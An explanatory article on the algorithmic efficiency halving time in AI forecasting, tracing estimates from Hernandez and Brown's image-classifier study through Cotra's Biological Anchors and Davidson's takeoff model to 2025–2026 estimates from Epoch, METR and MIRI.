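# Algorithmic efficiency halving time in forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

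## The 2020 measurement from image classifiers and Cotra's forecast

The algorithmic efficiency halving time is how long it takes for better methods and data to halve the computation needed to train an AI system to a fixed level of performance. One influential way to forecast when powerful AI will arrive is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, and then when somebody could afford that much. Better methods bring that date closer, as cheaper chips do. The halving time is also used in models of takeoff, the speed at which AI improves once it is already powerful. Since 2020, forecasters have used values ranging from three and a half years down to less than five months. The first important one came from a study of image classifiers.

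### Training compute, effective compute and the halving time

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is any change in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If it halves the required compute every T months, a result that takes C operations today will take C × 2^(−t/T) after t months. The yearly efficiency factor, by which the required compute falls each year, is 2^(12/T). A yearly factor of f corresponds to a halving time of 12 / log₂(f) months.

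| Halving time | Yearly efficiency factor | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.26 | 10 times |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 times |
| 16 months | 1.68 | about 180 times |
| 8 months | 2.83 | about 33,000 times |
| 4.6 months | 6 | about 60 million times |

The yearly factors look like modest disagreements. Compounded over the decades that a long-range forecast covers, they are enormous ones.

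Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, distinguishes physical FLOP from effective FLOP in its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. Effective FLOP is the physical FLOP a developer would have needed if algorithms had not improved. A run of 10²⁵ operations using methods eight times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 8 × 10²⁵ in 2020 terms. This calculation assumes that an efficiency gain measured on one task, at one scale, carries over to the task and scale being forecast.

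### Hernandez and Brown's measurement

The figure that forecasters first used came from OpenAI. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports how much less computation it took in 2019 than in 2012 to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, as well as AlexNet did. AlexNet is the 2012 network whose success set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy (the share of photographs for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses), which Hernandez and Brown's own copy of AlexNet had reached.

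They took sixteen network designs, trained most of them from existing open-source code with the suggested settings, and noted how many epochs (passes through the 1.28 million training images) each needed to match AlexNet. Epochs times images per epoch times operations per image gives the training compute. Since every model learned from the same images, the comparison captures progress in methods only. Six of the sixteen, counting AlexNet itself, held the record for least compute at some point:

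| Model | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed less training compute than AlexNet because it trained for only an eleventh as many epochs, though each epoch took more than twice as many operations. The ShuffleNets needed both fewer epochs and fewer operations per epoch.

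AlexNet trained for 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, according to information its designers supplied. Multiplying epochs by operations per image for each model, then dividing AlexNet's result by EfficientNet-b0's, gives the headline ratio of 44. (The absolute amounts in the paper's appendix are too large for their stated unit by a factor of about 260, but the error is the same for every model and doesn't affect the ratio.) A factor of 44 is about 5.5 halvings in seven years, or roughly one every 15 months. The published figure of 16 months describes the trend through all six record-holders, so a small difference from the endpoint calculation is expected. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the old rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years, would have yielded a factor of 11.

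The 16-month estimate depends somewhat on how efficiency is measured, but a halving time near a year and a half looks fairly solid for image classification in those years. AlexNet had nearly finished learning by epoch 62, and Hernandez and Brown point out that if its designers had stopped there, the total gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. That changes the halving time calculated from the endpoints only from 15 months to 17. Smoothing the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training mattered more for individual models, often improving measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with no meaningful difference in final performance. But a factor of two in the total gain is only one halving out of five and a half. A harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, gave a halving time of 17 months.

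Holding accuracy fixed makes the comparison meaningful, since a percentage point of accuracy has no natural equivalent in computation, but it also limits what the comparison can show. By 2019, a good model passed AlexNet's accuracy in its first few epochs. Designers tuned their networks for accuracy at the end of training, so the measurement tracks a quantity few of them were trying to improve. Hernandez and Brown expected that tuning for AlexNet's accuracy could only increase the gains. They counted only the computation used in the final training run, not in the search for a good design, and they left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips.

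The most serious omission is progress made before AlexNet. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's 2012 accuracy, and nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown give the example of the board game Go, where scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken a thousand or more times the compute that AlphaGo used. Efficiency on a task may therefore improve fastest before any system can do the task, and a measurement that begins with the first success misses that improvement. For this reason, they thought the 44-fold figure might be a strong underestimate of progress in image classification.

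Efficiency also improved faster on other tasks. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute three years later, a halving time of 6 months. It matched a stronger translation system from a year before with 9 times less compute, a halving time of 4 months. One Go program matched its predecessor with an eighth of the compute after about a year, and a rerun of OpenAI's system for the video game Dota matched the original with a fifth of the compute after two months. Hernandez and Brown treat the Go and Dota results separately because they were largely the work of single research groups over short periods. The translation results are harder to discount, though each compares only one pair of systems and neither covers seven years, as the vision data does.

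Hernandez and Brown's evidence did not establish how far their findings generalise. All the tasks had attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress, and they acknowledged that the same techniques might yield only small savings on other tasks, such as certain reasoning tasks. They also used their estimate, speculatively, to calculate the growth in effective compute. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and methods had become 25 times as efficient by their measure, so effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. This was relative to a hypothetical in which researchers scaled up 2012 models with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but no better ideas.

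### How Biological Anchors produces a date

Two months after that paper, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy built a full forecast around the same kind of multiplication. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft that people usually call Biological Anchors, asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative model. Transformative AI (TAI) here means AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. The answer is the first year in which

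spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gained since 2020 ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods.

The left-hand side is the effective compute that money can buy. The right-hand side is a probability distribution that spans many orders of magnitude, and most of the draft is about constructing it.

Nobody knew what a transformative model would take to train, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six guesses, the "anchors", from biology. The evolution anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. The lifetime anchor counts what one brain performs between birth and age 32. The genome anchor supposes a model with about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. The remaining three suppose a neural network that runs on roughly the brain's computing power and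 has the proportions of existing networks, and for these Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in a second. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, centred on 3 × 10¹⁴, and K·P^α is the number of training examples such a model needs, extrapolated from experiments on smaller networks. H, the effective horizon, is how many subjective seconds a trial must last before one can tell whether a change to the model helped. It might be one second for predicting the next word and years for research, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. The three neural network anchors cover short horizons (up to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years).

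Their median requirements run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later Astral Codex Ten blog post on the forecast. In Epoch AI's walkthrough, the three neural network anchors together have 65% of the probability, the evolution and genome anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

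Cotra wrote much less about the terms on the left-hand side. According to Epoch AI, her forecast assumes that the price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, Karnofsky writes that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021. He says spending might grow to a trillion dollars or more. Even at a trillion, cheaper hardware and better methods would together have to cut the cost by a factor of a million.

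Cotra could then calculate the probability that the requirement could be met by a given year. The probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. In the post releasing the work, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the quantitative estimates were very much in flux because she had put most of her effort into the structure.

### Cotra's halving times and her reasons for them

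People often summarise Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress as a halving time of two to three years. The full range is 2 to 3.5, as Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, records in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra set a separate value for each anchor, along with a ceiling on the total gain still available after 2020:

| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 methods | Halving time | Ceiling on total gain |
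|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | about 100 times |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years | about 100 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 years | about 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years | about 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years | about 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years | about 100,000 times |

The passages Hadshar quotes give the reason for this pattern. If training a transformative model already takes little compute, little waste remains to remove and further savings will come slowly, whereas a very large compute requirement leaves a lot of room for savings.

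The medium-horizon anchor caps algorithmic progress at a thousandfold gain, or about ten halvings. A steady two-year halving time would reach that ceiling in twenty years, around 2040, and a 16-month halving time would reach it in a little over thirteen. Putting a faster rate into the model without raising the ceiling therefore produces the same total improvement sooner.

Cotra took the 16 months from Hernandez and Brown as her main starting point. She also cited a result they report from optimisation software, where the time commercial solvers took on a fixed set of problems, with hardware held constant, halved every 13 months for 21 years. Hernandez and Brown caution that the man who built that benchmark ran one of the solver companies. Her third source, Grace's survey *Algorithmic progress in six domains* (2013), predates most of the deep learning boom. It looked at fields such as chess,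 Go and physics simulation, and found gains from algorithms roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Cotra did not examine the survey closely, partly because little of it concerned machine learning and partly because its results are hard to restate as the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, who thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

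She then lengthened these figures. In the passage, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, she argues that image classification and solver benchmarks are narrow problems with clear scores that large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. No comparable score exists for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. This argument has some force, but it fits the ImageNet measurement less well than it seems to, because researchers were competing on final accuracy, and in some cases on the cost of running a finished model, and reduced the compute needed to reach 79.1% only as a by-product.

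Cotra therefore argued that the computation needed to train a transformative model can fall only through work on proxies, when someone finds a better way to train image classifiers or language models and the improvement happens to carry over. How much of the improvement is lost in the transfer is an empirical question. Hernandez and Brown credited most of the 44-fold gain to techniques they considered relatively independent of the task, such as sparser connections between units, normalising the signals inside the network, and shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. This suggests that the loss need not be large, at least among tasks resembling those they studied.

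A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. If three such components each took a third of the training compute, halving the compute needed for one would cut the total by only a sixth. This consideration matters much less if one general method improves all the components.

Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.6, which she chose by judgment rather than calculation. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in whether to adjust and by how much, and she expected some readers to prefer an adjustment in the opposite direction. The paper she was using supported that in two ways. Its translation results showed progress two to four times as fast as its vision result, and its argument about capabilities that have not yet appeared applied directly to transformative AI.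 Her reasons for expecting slower progress were plausible, but the published measurements supported expecting faster progress at least as strongly.

Cotra wrote that, of the four main components of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." A 2022 forecasting tournament offers a rough comparison. Its superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, predicted gains in training efficiency on ImageNet that, by Hadshar's calculation, imply a halving time of 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. That is close to the 2020 measurement and well below Cotra's range. But the question covered only ImageNet, so the forecast doesn't test her adjustment for broader tasks.

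In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. The largest reason was that she had come to think automating most of the work of AI research would be enough to count as transformative, which requires a smaller model and shorter horizons. She also revised her figures for hardware prices and lowered her probability of a $1 billion training run by 2025. She appears to have left the halving times unchanged, since Hadshar, writing after the update, still lists 2 to 3.5 years as Cotra's input. By then Epoch had estimated a halving time of about nine months for image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten later identified algorithmic progress as the input that contributed most to the forecast's error.

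## Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch's faster estimates, 2022 to 2024

Cotra gave each anchor one halving time and held it constant until progress reached a ceiling. But AI that can help with AI research will probably come before AI that can transform the economy, and that help should make training more efficient sooner. Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, built a model around this feedback for his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). The model calculates the halving time, which shortens a little as people put more effort into research, and then a great deal as AI takes over the work.

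### The software equation

Davidson modeled how long takeoff would last, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In Open Philanthropy's summary of the model, the length of takeoff is a distance (how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first) divided by a speed (how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run).

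Davidson's best guess for the distance was four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. His evidence was indirect. Extrapolating language models' benchmark scores suggested four or five orders of magnitude between the first test they would master and the last. The correlation between brain size and IQ among humans suggested only about one. If the easiest tasks need training on one-second trials and the hardest need year-long ones, the distance could exceed seven.

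The speed depends on spending, on the price of computation and on algorithmic progress, which Davidson calls software. For software he used a standard equation from growth economics:

g(software) = r × g(cumulative research).

Here g is a growth rate, and cumulative research is all the research effort to date, in inflation-adjusted dollars. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r stays constant, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, because researchers find the easier ideas first.

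The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 25% multiplies efficiency by e^0.25, or 1.28, in a year. The halving time in years is ln 2 divided by the rate.

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time is an efficiency growth rate of 52% a year. For research effort, he used Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation, which counts the people publishing papers and adjusts for salaries. After a correction for inflation, effort in computer vision had grown by about 20% a year, which gives an r of roughly 2.5. Davidson then halved r to 1.25 to stay consistent with Cotra's assumption of about half the ImageNet rate.

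Both steps are uncertain. Davidson suspected that the author counts overstated the growth in research, since many authors are not full-time researchers, and slower growth in research would mean a higher r. He also saw reasons not to halve the result. Hernandez and Brown's other tasks had improved at least as fast, people he spoke to thought language models were improving faster than image classifiers, and some new methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. But he thought researchers might tend to measure progress where it is fastest. He varied r from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations. Raising it from 1.25 to 2.5 brought full automation forward by about three years.

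With r at 1.25 and research growing by 20% a year, software grows by 25% a year, which gives a halving time of 33 months. Davidson expected research to grow by 25% a year after "wake-up", the point at which governments and large companies grasp what advanced AI could be worth. According to Astral Codex Ten, he guessed that this would happen around 2034. Software would then grow by 31% a year, shortening the halving time to 27 months. Both halving times fall inside Cotra's range, so up to this point Davidson's model is no faster than hers.

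### How AI shortens the halving time

The change comes when research effort no longer depends on the number of people doing it. Davidson divides research into many tasks, which AI takes over one by one as training runs grow, while people move to the tasks that remain. In a simple version of the model, once AI can do about a quarter of cognitive tasks, its contribution to software becomes significant compared with the growth in human research.

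How much the remaining human tasks slow progress depends on a parameter, ρ, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson set ρ at −0.5, the value from the economic settings he considered most similar. Suppose research consists of two equally important halves, and AI supplies unlimited labour for one while human effort on the other stays the same. With ρ at −0.5, research output rises only fourfold. Partial automation therefore has a limited effect, and the largest acceleration comes when few human tasks are left.

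Once AI does all the research, better software increases the research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Davidson gives the example of a thousand AI researchers who take a year to double cumulative research. By then efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^r, so the same hardware runs 2^r thousand researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work. It takes less than a year if r is greater than 1, because the workforce has more than doubled, and more than a year if r is below 1.

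This is the condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software while hardware is held fixed. Davidson calls this a "software singularity". The equation also implies that each successive halving of the training requirement takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. Each halving takes 13% less time than the last at r = 1.25 and 34% less at r = 2.5, but 19% more at r = 0.8, the bottom of Davidson's range. His decision to halve r matters a good deal here because his central value is close to 1.

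Progress can be slow even in a software intelligence explosion, if the first halving is slow and each later one is only slightly quicker. Davidson expected the first halving to be quick. He started from 20,000 good researchers who double efficiency every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He multiplied this by 100 to account for the ideas that people will have used up by the time AI can do all the work, which gives 4 million researcher-years. A developer that trained its AI with 10³² operations over four months, then put a tenth of that computing power into research, could run about 100 million AI researchers. On those figures the first doubling takes about two weeks, though Davidson writes "~1 months".

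Neither that calculation nor the full simulation accounts for the time and computing power that experiments need, as Davidson acknowledges. The omission is serious because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a larger workforce does not bring more chips.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, show how the halving time changes in the simulations. Ten years before full automation, the median is 2.9 years. It falls to 2.4 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two, and 0.2 years (two to three months) at one. Nearly all of the change comes in the last few years, so Davidson's halving time was about as long as Cotra's for most of the period a 2023 forecast had to cover.

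He also allowed much more room for software improvement than Cotra's ceilings did. He expected r to fall as software approached physical limits, which would eventually end the acceleration, but he thought software could improve by many orders of magnitude in the months after full automation.

With human investment alone, a simple version of the model crosses the four orders of magnitude in about eight years. Modeling investment growth more carefully lengthens this to about twelve years, and adding AI's help with research and the wider economy shortens it to five. When Davidson varied all the inputs at once, the median fell to about three years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than he got from Cotra's model with the same distribution of training requirements. The date was earlier partly because AI helped with research and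 partly because Davidson allowed more spending on the largest training run.

### The growth rate at the start of the model

Later accounts differ on how fast effective compute grew at the start of Davidson's model. Some put it at about 2.5 times a year, while Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective gives 3.6 for both Cotra and Davidson. Davidson's written inputs support a figure close to 3.6, at least until 2030. He expected spending on the largest training run to rise 400-fold between 2022 and 2030, from about $10 million to $4 billion, which is 2.1 times a year. The computation a dollar buys had recently been growing by about 25% a year, and software improved at the same rate, so each contributes a factor of 1.28. The product of the three factors is about 3.5.

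The lower figure matches a later stage of the forecast. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, without help from AI, effective compute first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year as takeoff begins, or about fivefold. Growth slows to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5 times, when the largest training run can no longer use a growing share of the world's AI chips. A rate near 2.5 is also closer than 3.6 to Cotra's forecast, since Davidson calculates a rate of about 2.3 from her settings.

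In the early part of takeoff, before AI helps much, software supplies about a fifth of this growth, and spending supplies most of the rest. An error in the halving time therefore affected Davidson's takeoff estimate less than it would have in a model that relied mainly on algorithms.

Davidson seems to have known that the starting rate was slow. His argument that superintelligence would follow full automation within a year relies on software "already doubling roughly once per year", nearly three times as fast as in his model. In the slides, he cites Epoch's finding that algorithms had cut compute requirements by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade, which is a halving time of nine months. He adds that progress towards fully capable AI might be different. That is a fair caution, but it has to justify his model's halving time, which is almost four times as long as the measured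 one.

### Epoch's estimate for image classifiers

The nine-month figure came from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who returned to image classification in 2022 with a different method. They fitted a statistical model inspired by neural scaling laws, the regular relationships between a network's performance and its size, data and training compute (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024). The model estimates how much those inputs contribute to performance, and the remaining improvement over time is a measure of algorithmic progress.

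Erdil and Besiroglu then used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement. The technique averages what a factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 25 to 70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55% to more compute and 10 to 30% to more data. Most of the algorithmic progress saved compute rather than data.

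Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a nine-month halving time would multiply efficiency by about 650, whereas Hernandez and Brown, with a halving time of sixteen months, found a factor of 44. The most likely reason for the gap is that Hernandez and Brown tracked only the compute needed to match AlexNet. A method that mainly helps a strong classifier become an excellent one barely changes that figure, but a curve fitted to models of varying quality can capture its benefit.

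Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate depends on whether their fitted equation correctly describes what more compute would have achieved without better methods. Hernandez and Brown's direct comparison does not have this weakness.

### From a scaling law to a halving time for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models, which had become much more relevant to forecasts of powerful AI. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard text datasets, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they had the score, date, number of parameters and amount of training data. To stop a few papers from dominating the main analysis, they kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 of the 231.

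They began with a scaling law that researchers often call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. A, B, α and β are constants. The two fractions are the additional loss that comes from having a finite model and finite data.

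Ho and colleagues then let both errors shrink with the calendar, even when N and D stay fixed:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b·t).

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods reduce the two errors. Ho and colleagues estimated all of these constants by fitting them to the data, except E, which they could not estimate reliably. They mostly left E out, after checking that this made no practical difference to the halving time.

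The halving time follows in three steps:

1. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the first error by 2^(−α), and waiting t years multiplies it by e^(−a·t). The two are equal when t = (α/a) × ln 2. Call this time T_N. It is how long better methods take to do the work of doubling the model's size.
2. The same reasoning for data gives T_D = (β/b) × ln 2.
3. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, which gives 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

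To use invented numbers, if better methods were equivalent to doubling parameters every 24 months and data every 12, the halving time for compute would be 8 months. The fitted constants gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.4). Epoch AI's summary rounds the halving time to 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14.

The central estimate changed little when Ho and colleagues varied the equation. They tried about 90 versions and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months and a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. This interval is probably the better guide to the uncertainty, because it doesn't depend on one version being right. It corresponds to yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.6 times to more than 250 times.

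The uncertainty arises partly because methods improved and training runs grew over the same years, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the loss statistically. The calendar terms also include the effects of anything else that changed over time. Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from better training text, so their figure covers both. They note that researchers may also have drifted towards tests that make their models look better, but doubt that this could explain gains this large.

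Ho and colleagues' trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. No pair of models in their data shows a gain that large, so the figure comes from the fitted curve rather than from direct observation. Early researchers seldom trained models with enormous amounts of compute, which leaves little to compare with today's models. Ho and colleagues also warn that some methods help only at large scale, so their trend does not show that a very small modern model could match a much larger old one.

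The Transformer accounted for a good part of the gain. Epoch estimated that its advantage over competing designs was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate, though the interval ran from 3-fold to 46-fold. The average may therefore reflect one lucky breakthrough. However, when Epoch let the rate change at a chosen year, it found no clear slowdown after the Transformer appeared and no strong evidence of a lasting speed-up. The data were too noisy to rule out modest changes in either direction.

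The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, which uses large bodies of text. It leaves out post-training, such as fine-tuning, and techniques like prompting a model to reason in steps, which can greatly improve performance on practical tasks. If anything, this omission makes the measured rate too low for forecasting what AI will be able to do.

The longest halving time in the pooled interval, 17.6 months, is shorter than any that Cotra assumed, or that Davidson assumed for research by humans alone. Their caution about applying benchmark results to transformative AI could justify part of the difference, but neither had measured how large that adjustment should be.

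| Source | Basis | Halving time | Yearly efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Assumed, varies by anchor | 24 to 42 months | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, before wake-up | Assumed, human research only | 33 months | 1.3 |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, after wake-up | Assumed, human research only | 27 months | 1.4 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Measured, image classifiers, methods only | 16 months | 1.7 |
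| Erdil and Besiroglu | Measured, image classifiers | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Measured, language models, methods and data quality | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) |

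## Why estimates from 2025 and 2026 disagree

Epoch's 2024 estimate for language models, a halving time of about eight months, used data that stopped in 2023 and covered only pre-training. Central estimates from later studies range from about a 2-fold to a 60-fold efficiency gain per year. Much of the disagreement is statistical, because there is little data. But the researchers also measured different things, and experiments since late 2025 suggest that there may not be a single halving time.

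### Estimates from benchmark scores and task lengths

An estimate that spans several years needs a measure of performance that stays useful for the whole period, but models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

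They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones (which learn from a larger model's outputs), b rose by 0.297 a year. To get one year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much.

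Small errors in k change this result a great deal. LLaMA 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gave 0.12 and a factor of 20. Each generation's estimate used only four models, and the 95% intervals for the three generations together run from 1 to 50. Estimating k from every model with a known training compute lowered the yearly factor to 2.7. That figure is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the pooled k includes some algorithmic progress. A simple regression on compute and release date gave a yearly factor of 20.

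A slower estimate comes from the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that the horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.45 within two model families.

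Approximate figures show how they got from there to algorithmic progress:

1. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months, a continuous growth rate of 119% a year.
2. Dividing by 0.45 gives the growth in effective compute that this requires, about 264%.
3. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which accounts for 141%.
4. The remaining 123% is algorithmic progress, a factor of about 3.4 a year.

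Whitfill and colleagues' own data gave 3.5, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. The estimate includes post-training, but they urge caution because the 0.45 comes from only two families.

### Catching up with an existing capability

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and set a series of thresholds on an index of benchmark scores. For each threshold, he picked the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year at the median threshold, and about 60-fold per year in an average that gave more weight to the thresholds with better data.

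The individual results ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which suggests that single models have a large influence. One critic attributed this to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, very large models whose developers seemed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later model that matches Grok 3 with less compute might only be using methods that other developers already had. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded that the two models did not drive the result, but thought the average had still changed a lot for the loss of two data points. The median is the safer figure. The critic and Scher made similar predictions about the compute needed to match a September 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The critic expected it to fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher expected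 20-fold.

Scher said he was measuring catch-up, the fall in compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up can be much easier than getting there first, because a developer can train on the leading model's outputs, which is called distillation. A review for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also can't take a developer beyond the best existing model. Scher's estimate is therefore useful for predicting how quickly a capability will spread, but forecasts like Cotra's and Davidson's need the rate of efficiency improvement at the frontier, which could be much slower.

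### Differences between developers

Anson Ho, the lead author of both Epoch papers on language models, wrote that review in February 2026. It describes an objection from Parker Whitfill that applies to many of these estimates, including one for which Ho had assumed that every developer at a given date had equally good methods and data. If the developers with the largest training runs also have the best methods, attributing all of their advantage to compute will overstate the effect of compute and understate algorithmic progress. If developers with small budgets have the best methods, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high. Ho acknowledges that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated, which would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years.

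Ho, Denain and colleagues avoided much of this problem by estimating k within one family of models, but their estimate relies on only twelve models.

Ho's own best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He trusts the general size more than any particular number because several methods point to at least a severalfold yearly gain. His guess includes gains from post-training, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how large those are. Among downloadable reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering), capability at a fixed pre-training loss has risen about half as fast as the frontier for such models. This suggests that around half of their recent improvement came from something other than better pre-training.

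| Source | Basis | Halving time | Yearly efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 6.6 months | 3.5 (1.9 to 37) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 4.6 months | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's own guess | Judgment, all training | 3.6 months | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up | 3 months | 16 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up | 2 months | about 60 |

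### Gains that grow with compute

Ho found rates like his own hard to reconcile with what researchers had invented. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10-fold each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different.

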